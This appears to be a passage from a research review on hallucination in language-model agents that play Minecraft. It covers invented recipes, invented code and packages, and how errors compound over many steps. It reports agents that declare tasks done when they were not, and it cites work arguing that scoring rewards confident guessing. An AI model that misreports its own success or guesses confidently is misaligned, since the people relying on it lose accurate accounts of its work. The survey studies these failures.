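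DECKARD alternates between two phases. In the first, which Nottingham and colleagues call "Dream", the agent identifies items it has not yet obtained but whose predicted ingredients it has. Given a particular goal, it keeps only those the model predicts are necessary for that goal. For example, an agent with planks could try to make a door or a stick next. If its goal is a wooden pickaxe, it chooses the stick, because the predicted recipe for the pickaxe includes sticks but not doors.

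In the second phase, "Wake", the agent gathers the ingredients and tries to obtain the item. If it succeeds, it marks the item as verified and replaces the predicted requirements with those it observed. If it has tried all the candidates several times without success, it begins exploring from any verified item, including those the model did not consider useful. To collect each new kind of item, the agent must also train a small add-on to a neural network that has learned from videos of people playing.

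With the model's recipes, the agent learned to craft a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million game steps, compared with 32 million without them. Most of the reduction came from training only for the items it needed, such as logs and cobblestone. Without the recipes, it learned to collect about fifteen kinds of items on the way to the pickaxe. The recipes helped less when the agent explored without a goal. Without them, it took about twice as long to discover that it could mine cobblestone with a wooden pickaxe.

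The agent also corrected some of the model's errors. Codex had predicted that players could collect glass without crafting it or using any tool, but they make it from sand in a furnace. The agent eventually made glass and replaced the false entry. The most common errors were wrong quantities, which did little harm because the agent often ended up with more ingredients than it needed.

To test how many errors DECKARD could tolerate, Nottingham and colleagues added or deleted edges in the correct graph. Even with many errors, the agent learned to craft a stone pickaxe faster than it did without any recipes. But every added edge made sand an ingredient, and sand is a real item that the agent can find. An invented ingredient is worse because the agent can never find it. The experiment therefore does not show that DECKARD can tolerate the kind of error that made nearly a quarter of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's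 graph unreachable.

Lee and colleagues make a related criticism of DECKARD, which replaces a recipe only after it has obtained the item and so never revises one that keeps failing. They add that DECKARD cannot tell whether it failed because the recipe was wrong or because it chose the wrong action, such as crafting an item that it should have smelted. Their own agent, XENON, revises recipes after repeated failures.

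### Why models invent facts

One likely cause is that the relevant facts are rare in the training text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) tested this with general trivia questions. Models answered more accurately when more training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, and the paper reports causal as well as correlational evidence for this. Larger models learned rare facts better, but the paper estimates that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on the rarest ones. Adding retrieved text to the prompt made accuracy depend less on how often a fact had appeared in training.

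None of the studies described here repeated this test with Minecraft recipes, though some of their results fit the explanation. Codex did better on tools, which almost every beginner's guide covers, than on items in general. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's predictions were entirely wrong for the six goals based on redstone, a material used in machinery that many players never build. But neither study measured how often these items appear in the training text, and redstone recipes may also be harder for other reasons. Yu and Lu found that further training on the recipes improved open-weight models' answers. This shows that the models could learn the facts, but it doesn't explain why they hadn't already.

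Average scores can hide this pattern. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that existing evaluation practices obscure how models perform on rare facts. A Minecraft test that mostly covers common tools would have this problem.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason to expect such errors, even if the training text contains no mistakes. They start with a simpler task, which is to decide whether a given statement is true or false. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones. Any language model can perform this task if one labels a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of false statements. The test consists half of true statements and half of randomly chosen false ones.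 If err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share that the model labels incorrectly, the share of false statements it generates is at least

$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

*δ* measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies at that threshold, and is usually small after the first stage of training. |*V*|/|*E*| is also small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for instance, has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. If a model mislabels 10% of statements about birthdays, nearly 20% of the birthday statements it generates will be false.

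Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate for such facts after the first stage of training should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once indicate how many others are missing altogether, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed others.

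This result applies only partly to Minecraft, because recipes often follow patterns. A sword takes one stick and two units of a material such as stone, iron or diamond, so a model can work out a sword recipe it has never seen. The same reasoning could lead it to invent a copper sword in a version of the game without one. Basic recipes, such as the one for charcoal, must also appear many times in any large collection of internet text, so rarity is a weak explanation when a small model gets them wrong. Kalai and colleagues' analysis allows for another explanation, that a model may be too limited to represent a pattern even when examples are plentiful.

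Another possible cause is that training text mixes different versions of the game, along with mods. In version 1.16.5, which Lee and colleagues used for some of their experiments, players make iron ingots from iron ore. In version 1.19, which Yu and Lu used, they usually use raw iron, because mining the ore no longer gives the ore itself. Web pages about the two versions look much alike, and many do not state which one they describe. A model trained on both could easily give a recipe from the wrong version.

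Mods could have the same effect. Voyager's copper sword may have come from text about a mod or, just as plausibly, from the pattern of the other swords. None of these studies tried to separate the two explanations. A researcher could test them by asking a model for the recipes of items that exist only in mods and have unusual ingredients. A model that gave these recipes as part of the standard game would be mixing sources, since it could not have worked them out from a pattern.

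Training may also reward guessing. Many tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of guessing how much cobblestone a furnace takes, a guess earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers therefore encourage confident guesses when they optimise models for the usual scoring, and repeat the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). OpenAI's web page about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that the tests "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing over honesty about uncertainty.

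The argument is theoretical, and none of the Minecraft studies tested it. Their prompts also required an answer. Lee and colleagues, asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to correct its recipes, told it that it "MUST" output the required items and offered it a dollar for doing well. Nottingham and colleagues asked Codex to fill in an entry for every item. Some of the false recipes may therefore be guesses that the models would not have made if allowed to decline.

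A model may still invent an answer when it is allowed to decline. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A similar test for recipes would ask the same questions with and without the option to decline and compare the number of false answers.

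## Invented code

An agent that acts by writing programs can fail even when its model has every recipe right. For example, the model might give the correct recipe for a furnace, eight cobblestone, and the character might be carrying them, but the model then writes `bot.makeFurnace()`. The Mineflayer library has no such function, so the program stops with an error instead of making a furnace. This is invented code, a hallucination about a library's programming interface, which is the set of functions it offers and the arguments they accept. A planner that only picks from a few ready-made actions cannot make this mistake.

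Invented code may call a function that does not exist, or call a real function with the wrong arguments or on the wrong object. JavaScript, the language of Mineflayer programs, does not check for these errors in advance, so a program runs until it reaches the faulty line. By then the character may have walked a long way or used up some of its materials.

### Why a little-used library invites invention

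Function names and arguments are largely a matter of convention. Mineflayer's function for breaking a block is called `dig`, but `mine` would do just as well. It takes an object describing the block and its position, though it could have taken the block's name. A model trained on few Mineflayer programs has to rely on patterns from other libraries, so the calls it generates may be wrong but will often look reasonable.

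In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) measured how a function's rarity affects whether models' calls to it are valid. They built 622 short Python tasks, each requiring one particular function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud-computing libraries. They counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. They checked each answer by making a dummy function with the same required and optional arguments as the real one and testing whether the model's call fitted it. The table shows the percentage of valid calls for six of the twelve models they tested, of which only GPT-4o is proprietary.

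| Model | Over 100 appearances | 11–100 | 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 2B | 79.5 | 26.7 | 4.5 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 84.4 | 37.3 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 88.8 | 52.0 | 13.5 |
| Granite Code 8B | 85.9 | 62.7 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 90.2 | 70.0 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.7 | 78.7 | 38.6 |

With common functions, even the smallest model was only 14 percentage points behind GPT-4o. With rare ones, most of the small models got fewer than one call in five right, and GPT-4o also failed more than half the time. The 33-billion-parameter open-weight model did nearly as well as GPT-4o. Some of the invalid calls used a real function that was wrong for the task, not an invented one.

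Mineflayer is a specialised library for Minecraft bots, so its functions are probably much rarer in training data than those of a popular web library, though none of the studies described here counted how often they appear. Wang and colleagues added further functions for Voyager in 2023, such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem`, and a model with older training data can get these only from the prompt.

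Voyager's programs also call functions in two styles. Mineflayer's functions belong to an object called `bot`, as in `bot.dig(...)`, while Voyager's stand alone and take the bot as their first argument, as in `mineBlock(bot, "dirt", 1)`. A model can easily confuse the two.

### A program for collecting dirt

*Improving embodied LLM agents' capabilities through collaboration* (Colle, 2024), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, adapted Voyager to run on open-weight models. An appendix compares two programs for getting a block of dirt, which a player can dig up with bare hands. GPT-4 wrote one, and an open-weight model wrote the other. The appendix does not name the open-weight model, but Colle's experiments used Mistral and Mixtral. The table lists the problems in the open-weight model's code in the order it would run.

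| Step in the program | Problem |
|---|---|
| Check for dirt with `bot.inventory.contains('dirt')` | The inventory has no `contains` function. |
| If there is none, call `collectNecessaryItems(bot)` | The model never wrote this function. |
| Dig with `bot.dig('dirt', -17, 71, 134)` | `dig` needs an object describing a block, but the program passes a name and three coordinates. |
| Stop with an error unless `dig` returns the block | `dig` returns nothing, even when it succeeds. |
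| Call `bot.inventory.add('dirt')` | A program cannot put items in the inventory. The character has to pick up the dirt. |

The coordinates are a separate hallucination, this one about the scene. Colle describes them as a random position in the world, so even a correct call to `dig` would have aimed at the wrong place.

The explanation before the code also contradicts it, describing `dig` as taking one argument when the code passes four. The opening check makes little sense either, because it requires the character to have dirt before collecting dirt. After the code, the model added a note that the user could replace `collectNecessaryItems` or leave it out. That would be sensible advice for a programmer editing the program, but an agent runs the program immediately, with nobody there to supply the missing function.

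The program would stop at the mistake in the first row of the table, so the error message would mention only `contains` and none of the later mistakes. If the model fixed one mistake per attempt, it would use up the four rounds Voyager allows before it reached the last row.

GPT-4's program looks up dirt in the inventory by its item number, searches for a dirt block within 32 blocks, and then calls `mineBlock(bot, "dirt", 1)`. All of these functions exist, and the arguments are correct. Much of the program's advantage comes from `mineBlock`, which finds the block, digs it and collects the result. Voyager's prompt lists this function, so the comparison partly shows that GPT-4 used what its prompt supplied, while the open-weight model tried to dig with a function it had not learned. GPT-4's plan also includes a step to confirm that the dirt has reached the inventory, but its code skips this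 check and announces that it has obtained one block, which would be false if the character had failed to pick up the dirt.

Another faulty program in the appendix mixes up Voyager's functions with Mineflayer's. It calls `bot.craftItem(diamondOre, ironOre)` and `bot.mineBlock(targetBlock)` as though both functions belonged to the bot, and gives them the wrong arguments. It also contains the invented fact that digging dirt requires a diamond or iron pickaxe. Even if every function call were corrected, the program would still give up because the character has no pickaxe.

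Colle chose these programs to illustrate typical failures, so they show what invented code looks like in Minecraft but not how common it is.

### Minecraft scores in Orak

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ORAK*, compared 15 models on twelve video games, including Minecraft. The Minecraft agent had to make eight items: a crafting table, a stone pickaxe, a furnace, a bucket, a golden sword, a diamond pickaxe, an enchanting table and a nether portal. The character always started empty-handed at the same spot in the same world. For each item, the agent had three attempts of up to 100 steps, and an attempt succeeded only if the item appeared in the inventory. At each step the model wrote JavaScript for Mineflayer, and the prompt described eight ready-made functions modelled on Voyager's.

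| Model | Group in Orak | Minecraft score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | open-source | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | open-source | 0.0 |
| Minitron 4B and 8B | open-source | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open-source | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | open-source | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | proprietary | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | proprietary | 46.0 |
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 71.0 |
| GPT-5 | proprietary | 73.0 |
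| o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | proprietary | 75.0 |

Three people new to the game averaged 70.8. All eight models in the open-source group scored 0.0, so none made even a crafting table. Five of the six small models never produced code that would run with Mineflayer. The sixth, Minitron 8B, sometimes moved the character and mined wood, but got no further.

Park and colleagues do not separate invented functions from malformed code, so their scores do not show how many of these failures were hallucinations. They also do not explain why the two larger open-source models failed.

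The grouping also exaggerates the difference between open-weight and proprietary models. DeepSeek's R1, whose weights are public, scored 41.7, so an open-weight model can play Minecraft in this way. But R1 has 671 billion parameters, more than nine times as many as the largest model in the open-source group.

Following Voyager, the agent already used two kinds of retrieval, one from knowledge about the game and one from a skill library. The eight models that scored zero did so despite having both, and despite a prompt that listed the functions with their correct names and arguments. The skill library unsurprisingly did not help them, because a model that never succeeds has no successful programs to store.

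Park and colleagues chose this design because it worked best for GPT-4o, which may have put the other models at a disadvantage. They suggest that extra components can make the prompt too complicated for a small model. But Llama 3.2 3B also scored zero in Minecraft with every simpler design they tried.

The simpler designs reveal more about GPT-4o:

| Design of the agent | GPT-4o's Minecraft score (%) |
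|---|---|
| Zero-shot: the model only writes code | 0.0 |
| With planning | 13.0 |
| With reflection on failed attempts | 50.0 |
| With reflection and planning | 50.0 |
| With reflection, planning, knowledge retrieval and a skill library | 71.0 |

Without reflection or planning, GPT-4o did no better than a model with one billion parameters. Its advantage therefore seems to depend heavily on correcting its code after a failure. Park and colleagues credit the skill library with the rise from 50 to 71, but the agent's final version also added knowledge retrieval, so either could be responsible.

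### Invented packages and functions in ordinary programming

Larger studies of invented code come from ordinary programming, and many count invented packages. A package is a bundle of code that programmers publish in a public registry for others to install. An invented package is easy to detect because its name is missing from the registry. It is also a security risk, since an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models often invent.

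Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models. They collected package names from the installation commands in the code and asked each model which packages were necessary. Of the 2.23 million package names, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the proprietary models, all of them versions of GPT, and 21.7% for the open-weight models. Even the best open-weight model, a small DeepSeek-Coder, invented 13.6% of the packages it named.

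Many of the invented package names recurred when the prompts were repeated. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same invented name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. If invented function names for a game library recur similarly, an agent that only tries again will often repeat its mistake.

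Such counts can be too high. Registries do not list the modules that come with a programming language, such as Python's `math`, so a simple lookup marks them as invented. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies made this mistake. In its tests of eight small models, the mistake would have raised the average rate for Python from 24.7% to 32.3%. An error of this size could explain some, but not all, of the gap that Spracklen and colleagues found.

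Among the largest models, the gap between open-weight and proprietary models may since have closed. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five recent models and checked the package names they produced against the live registries. Each model invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of its package names. The only open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One model is weak evidence about open-weight models in general, and DeepSeek's service may have switched to a newer version during the test. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so some of these models may have been trained on them.

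Small open-weight models still invent far more package names. Djire and colleagues asked each model they tested to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks in four programming languages. The table gives the share of invented names after the correction for built-in modules.

| Model | All four languages (%) | JavaScript only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.4 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 39.2 | 30.0 |
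| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 20.9 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.9 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 | 24.5 |

In each family with two sizes, the larger model's rate was roughly half the smaller one's. Size predicted the rate poorly across families, since Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model in the table, did worse than four smaller ones. These rates are not directly comparable with Churilov's because the prompts differed.

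A Minecraft agent rarely has to choose a package, because its developer has already installed Mineflayer, so invented functions are a greater danger than invented packages. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark in which models write tests for existing software, sorts invented code into packages that do not exist, functions that do not exist in real packages, and wrong arguments. In Go, missing functions made up 71.2% of the invented code and missing packages 23.2%. When the models also received context from the software project, the share of missing packages fell to 3.9% and that of missing functions rose to 85.9%. Because these are shares of the invented code, the number of invented functions did not necessarily rise. In Ruby and PHP, however, missing packages accounted for more than three quarters of the invented code, with or without the context.

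*Hallucination Inspector* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 on updating 51 pieces of Android code to use newer functions. It found 15 invented names that stood on their own, such as constants and imports, and 28 invented functions attached to real objects. The error in the dirt program is of the second kind, since `bot.inventory.add` is an invented function attached to the real inventory object.

Models are especially likely to invent code when the prompt already contains a false name. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy and gave them to 17 open-weight models. One request was for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a JavaScript package that does not exist. DeepSeek V3.2 responded with an installation command, a list of options and a security tip, and 15 of the other 16 models also complied.

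When a request involved a plausible but nonexistent package or feature, models with up to 7 billion parameters invented code 88% of the time, and those with at least 80 billion did so 61% of the time. Size made a much bigger difference for logically or mathematically impossible requests, where the rate fell from 84% to 32%. A model can sometimes work out that an algorithm is impossible, but it can't determine by reasoning alone whether somebody has published a package.

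These high rates come from an unusual situation where the user has asserted that the package exists. A game agent can end up in a similar position because its prompt often includes its own failed program. Colle observed that once an earlier program had used a shovel to dig dirt, the agent could not go back to digging by hand.

### Programs that run but do the wrong thing

Dasu and colleagues distinguish invented code from ordinary bugs by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the program without changing what it is based on. A loop that mines two logs when the task calls for three has an ordinary bug, because correcting the number fixes it. The call `bot.inventory.add('dirt')` is invented code. The program has to obtain the dirt in some other way, so debugging the call cannot make it work.

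A model may also choose a real function that is wrong for the task. *LibEvoBench* (2026), which tests models on successive versions of Python libraries such as NumPy, classifies this as confusion, not fabrication. It has separate categories for names that have never existed and for names that exist only in a version other than the one requested, much as the recipe for a copper sword exists only in some versions of Minecraft.

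Valid code can also depend on an invented fact, as when Voyager tried to use cobblestone as fuel. A call such as `smeltItem(bot, "raw_iron", "cobblestone", 3)` uses a real function with arguments of the right kind. The function's documentation might not reveal the mistake, but a list of fuels would. Other programs fail without any invented code or facts. Colle describes one that explored at random in search of dirt, although there was a dirt block next to the character, and then got stuck in an infinite loop.

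The distinction matters because an invented function usually produces an error message. If the next prompt includes the message "bot.inventory.add is not a function", the model at least has evidence of which call to replace. A program that runs but sends the agent in the wrong direction produces no such message. GPT-4o improved in Orak when it could reflect on failed attempts, which fits this explanation, although Park and colleagues did not test the effect of error messages separately.

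Some invented code, however, fails silently. When a JavaScript program reads a property that does not exist, it gets `undefined` instead of an error. For example, Mineflayer stores the character's hunger level as `bot.food`. If a model writes a program that makes the character eat whenever `bot.hunger` is below six, the comparison is always false, and the program never makes the character eat.

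## How false beliefs lead to failed tasks

The case for retrieval rests on the assumption that agents often fail because they act on false claims, such as a wrong recipe or a function that does not exist. Researchers often call these claims the agent's false beliefs. One false belief can stop a task, since most goals in Minecraft depend on a chain of items, and an agent that needs ten recipes has to get all ten right.

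### Random and persistent errors

Suppose a model gives each of ten recipes correctly with probability 0.9, and an error in one recipe makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The probability that all ten are right is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Now suppose the agent can try each recipe three times and the model's errors are random, so that each try is a fresh draw. The model fails on a recipe only if it is wrong all three times, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.001. The chance of getting through the whole chain rises to

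$$(1 - 0.1^3)^{10} \approx 0.99$$

If the errors are persistent, the model gives the same wrong recipe on every try, so the chance of success stays at 0.35 despite retries. The table also shows a mixed case, where the model always gets 5% of recipes wrong and makes random errors on the rest.

| Kind of error | Tries per recipe | Chance for one recipe | Chance for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | 1 | 0.900 | 0.35 |
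| Random | 3 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| Half random, half persistent | 3 | 0.950 | 0.60 |
| Persistent | 3 | 0.900 | 0.35 |

Two models that both answer 90% of recipe questions correctly can therefore perform very differently as planners if one makes random errors and the other repeats the same errors. With three tries per recipe, the first completes almost every chain. The second completes about a third of them, and more tries don't help. Testing each question only once doesn't reveal this difference.

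Real models make both persistent and one-off errors. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated prompts that had produced an invented package, some produced the same package every time and others never produced it again. The 7-billion-parameter model that Lee and colleagues tested repeated false recipes even after receiving feedback that the recipes had failed.

The calculation is only a rough guide to task success. Some errors are harmless, such as a recipe that lists too many ingots. Errors also tend to cluster, because a model that gives the right recipe for a stone pickaxe will probably give the right one for an iron pickaxe too. This clustering makes an error-free chain more likely than calculated.

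### Errors that cause more errors

The same arithmetic applies to any task with many steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how long a task can be before a model's chance of finishing it without a mistake falls to *s*, if it performs each step correctly with probability *p*:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 7-step task, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time has about the same chance of completing a 69-step task. These figures assume that the model's accuracy at each step stays constant and that it never corrects a mistake.

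Sinha and colleagues then tested whether *p* stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several common words. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt therefore contained all the necessary knowledge, and the model had nothing to plan. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of being error-free by turn 15.

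The models also became less accurate with each turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so the longer prompt caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models were just as affected by errors in their earlier answers, but models that reasoned at length before answering were not.

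The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same family of Qwen3 models and found that a simpler count, which went up by one each turn, stayed accurate where the running total had failed.

These results support using retrieval to prevent early errors, which can make later errors more likely. But they also weaken part of the case for retrieval, because the models in this experiment failed even though their prompts already contained every fact they needed.

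### How an error outlasts the attempt

A failed program left in the next prompt can lead an agent to repeat its mistake. In Colle's experiments, an agent that had been using a shovel could not go back to digging by hand, even when a person told it to. Colle suggests letting the agent clear its context and restart with only its latest reflections.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls this kind of failure "history error accumulation". The agent reuses an early mistake in later steps as if it were correct, so its work can be internally consistent and still be wrong. This also makes the original mistake hard to find.

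Gemini, a proprietary model, made a similar error while playing the original Pokémon game. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, it spent many hours looking for Tea, an item that isn't in that game. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the player has to bring Tea to a thirsty guard who blocks the way. The report uses the term "context poisoning" for when false information about the game gets into the agent's goals and summaries. The agent rereads these at every step, so the effect can take a very long time to undo.

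A skill library can preserve an error for even longer. If Voyager's judging step passes a faulty program, the agent retrieves it for similar tasks and may build other programs on it. For example, a function for collecting cobblestone might break the blocks but leave them on the ground. Every program that calls it to make a furnace or a stone pickaxe would fail, even if the rest of its code were correct. Wang and colleagues did not count how many of Voyager's stored programs were faulty.

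Adding a second agent does not necessarily help. In *MindForge*, Lică, Colle and colleagues (2024) let pairs of agents running the same small open-weight model discuss their failures in the game's chat. They tested three models on collecting dirt and collecting wood, with 24 trials each. The pairs did worse than a single agent in four of the six comparisons and no better in the other two. Lică and colleagues describe this as "the blind leading the blind", with the agents reinforcing each other's false beliefs. But where the pairs did worse, they succeeded in only one to three fewer trials out of 24, which could easily be chance.

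### Believed and actual success

Retries help only if the agent notices that it has failed. Colle therefore recorded whether the agent judged at the end of each run that it had collected dirt, and whether there was dirt in its inventory. This gives four possible outcomes.

| Agent's judgement | Dirt in the inventory | No dirt in the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Correct: the agent moves on | False success: the agent moves on without the dirt |
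| Failure | False failure: the agent repeats a finished task | Correct: the agent tries again |

Colle calls the two mistaken outcomes "hallucinated task success" and "hallucinated task failure". He counts a run as successful whenever the dirt is in the inventory, regardless of the agent's verdict. Relying on the agent's verdict would overcount successes if hallucinated success were more common than hallucinated failure.

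False success is usually the more damaging mistake. The agent stops trying, moves on to tasks that require the missing item, and in Voyager also adds a bad program to the library. Suppose the errors in the ten-recipe example are random and the agent has three tries, but it mistakes half of its failures for successes. The chance of getting each recipe right falls from 0.999 to 0.947, and the chance of getting all ten right falls from 0.99 to 0.58. If the agent mistook every failure for a success, it would never retry, and the chance of getting all ten right would again be 0.35.

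In one of Colle's examples, the agent had no dirt. The model judging the attempt noted that the character could dig up nearby grass with its bare hands, and it marked the task as a success because the task was possible, even though the character had not done it.

The same error occurs in agents that play from images. *Lumine* (2025), which presents an agent for three-dimensional open-world games, calls it "Premature Completion" and reports that the model bases its later reasoning on the supposed success. More often, though, the model described things that were not on the screen or misread the character's condition, such as its health.

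An agent that wrongly concludes it has failed wastes time and may discard a working program. Wang and colleagues report that Voyager's judging step sometimes failed to recognise string, which spiders drop, as a sign that the character had killed a spider. Colle saw more of these false failures when two agents worked together. Their rounds lasted 88 seconds on average, compared with 227 for a single agent, and he suggests they may have agreed too quickly that they had failed.

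A judge can also be right that a task failed without helping the agent recover. Lică and colleagues ran Voyager on small open-weight models and found that its judging step did not help the agent recover from early mistakes. With Mistral 7B, for example, the agent assumed it needed a tool to collect dirt. A correct verdict of failure does not remove that belief unless the critique also identifies it.

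### Voyager without its judge or GPT-4

In 2023, Wang and colleagues removed or replaced Voyager's parts one at a time to test how much each part mattered. They used the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the experiments are mainly of historical interest. The complete agent discovered 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting.

Removing the judging step reduced the number of items the agent obtained by 73%, more than removing any other type of feedback. The agent obtained 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did. If these figures are applied to the complete agent's 63 items, it would have obtained about 17 without the judging step and 11 with GPT-3.5.

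The first result shows that an agent needs some way to decide whether to retry a task or move on. It does not show how much damage false verdicts do, because the experiment removed the judge instead of making it less accurate. The second result does not separate invented functions from the many other ways a weaker model's code can fail.

The largest drop, 93%, came when a random order of tasks replaced Voyager's method of choosing them. Wang and colleagues explain that some tasks are too hard if the agent attempts them too early. An agent could therefore lose most of its performance without holding any false belief about recipes or code.

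### The failures in MineNPC-Task

*MineNPC-Task* describes failures in more detail. Eight experienced Minecraft players gave a GPT-4o agent 44 tasks of their own, such as harvesting wheat for bread or building a wall. The agent divided these into 216 subtasks and failed 71 (about 33%). The paper groups 52 of these failures by type and leaves the other 19 uncategorised. The last column below is an assessment based on the paper's short descriptions.

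| Type of failure | Number | Examples | Possible hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code or execution | 24 | Invalid coordinates, actions triggered at the wrong time, a quantity of "not a number" | Some |
| Inventory or tools | 10 | A missing tool, harvesting with a pickaxe | Some |
| Misunderstood context | 7 | An ambiguous request | Unlikely |
| Reference | 6 | "The block I'm looking at" | Unlikely |
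| Navigation | 5 | A destination that moves or is poorly defined | Unlikely |
| Uncategorised | 19 | None given | Unknown |

When an agent calls a function with the wrong kind of coordinates, it is inventing code, whereas a quantity of "not a number" probably comes from an ordinary bug in a calculation. When an agent tries to use a tool it doesn't have, it is relying on a false claim about its inventory. The phrase "the block I'm looking at" causes a different problem, because the agent can't see what the player sees.

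At most 34 of the 52 categorised failures could therefore involve hallucination. Including all 19 uncategorised failures would raise this upper limit to 53 of 71, or 75%, but the true share could be far lower. The paper reports these patterns "without assuming causality", and it tested only one model, which is now old.

A person can do a lot to help an agent recover from failure. Tasks averaged 4.9 subtasks, each with a 67% success rate, so if failures were independent, only about one task in seven would finish without a failed subtask. Yet most players eventually reached their goals. Five of the eight players got a failed task to work by simplifying it, clarifying a parameter or guiding the agent by hand, which is help that an agent playing alone doesn't get.

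### Failures that recipes cannot prevent

One objection to the case for retrieval is that many tasks fail for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge, and *MineExplorer* offers some evidence for this. It excludes tasks that depend heavily on knowledge specific to Minecraft, such as unusual crafting recipes, which leaves 1,497 of the original 3,382. It then combines these into tasks of up to four steps, with instructions that don't state every step.

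The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 78% of the one-step tasks but only 33% of those with two steps, 21% with three and 12% with four. If each additional step had multiplied the chance of success by 0.78, it would have completed 60%, 47% and 36% of the two-, three- and four-step tasks. The longer tasks must have added other difficulties, such as working out the unstated steps within three minutes of play.

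Human reviewers found that navigation was the most common cause of the model's failures, while pursuing the wrong goal accounted for only about 10%. The model had to navigate using images and direct control of the character, so navigation would probably cause a smaller share of failures in an agent that uses Mineflayer, which has ready-made functions for finding blocks and walking to them.

In the Minecraft experiments in *StructAgent* (2026), the main problem with iron tools and more advanced items was clicking in the wrong place. The crafting code calculated the cursor's movements without feedback from the screen, and small inaccuracies made the cursor miss the ingredient slots. The agent could repeat a single crafting step more than 100 times and still not have the item when its time ran out. This error is also persistent, but a correct recipe would not fix it. In other runs, the agent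 put down a crafting table, walked away and could no longer reach it.

A recipe or wiki page may not correct the false belief that caused a task to fail. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) gives two examples from a Minecraft agent that succeeded at every simple task but at only 10% of difficult ones. In one, the planner told the character to mine stone with its bare hands, which a line from the wiki could have prevented. In the other, it sent the character to collect wood in a desert with no trees. Wood does come from trees, but the planner needed information about its surroundings.

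The same problem arises in household planning, which *SIMMER* (2026) tests. It reports that models most often fail because they ignore physical limits. For example, a model may try to pick up an egg while holding a bowl, even though the agent can hold only one object. Models also try to pour from empty containers. Such an action relies on a false claim about the scene, so it is a hallucination, but to avoid it the model has to keep track of its own earlier actions.

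### What a study would have to count

Sorting failures into types afterward is not enough to show how many were caused by false beliefs. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that a failure can originate in several steps, and that the outcome depends on both the model and its environment. A run may contain a false recipe but fail for another reason, or it may contain two faults, either of which would have made it fail.

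To test whether false claims cause failure, a study would have to count them in successful runs as well as failed ones. Finding a false recipe in 60% of failed runs, for example, would be much weaker evidence that false recipes cause failure if 55% of successful runs also contained one. The study would also have to record whether the agent acted on each claim and whether it repeated the claim after a failure.

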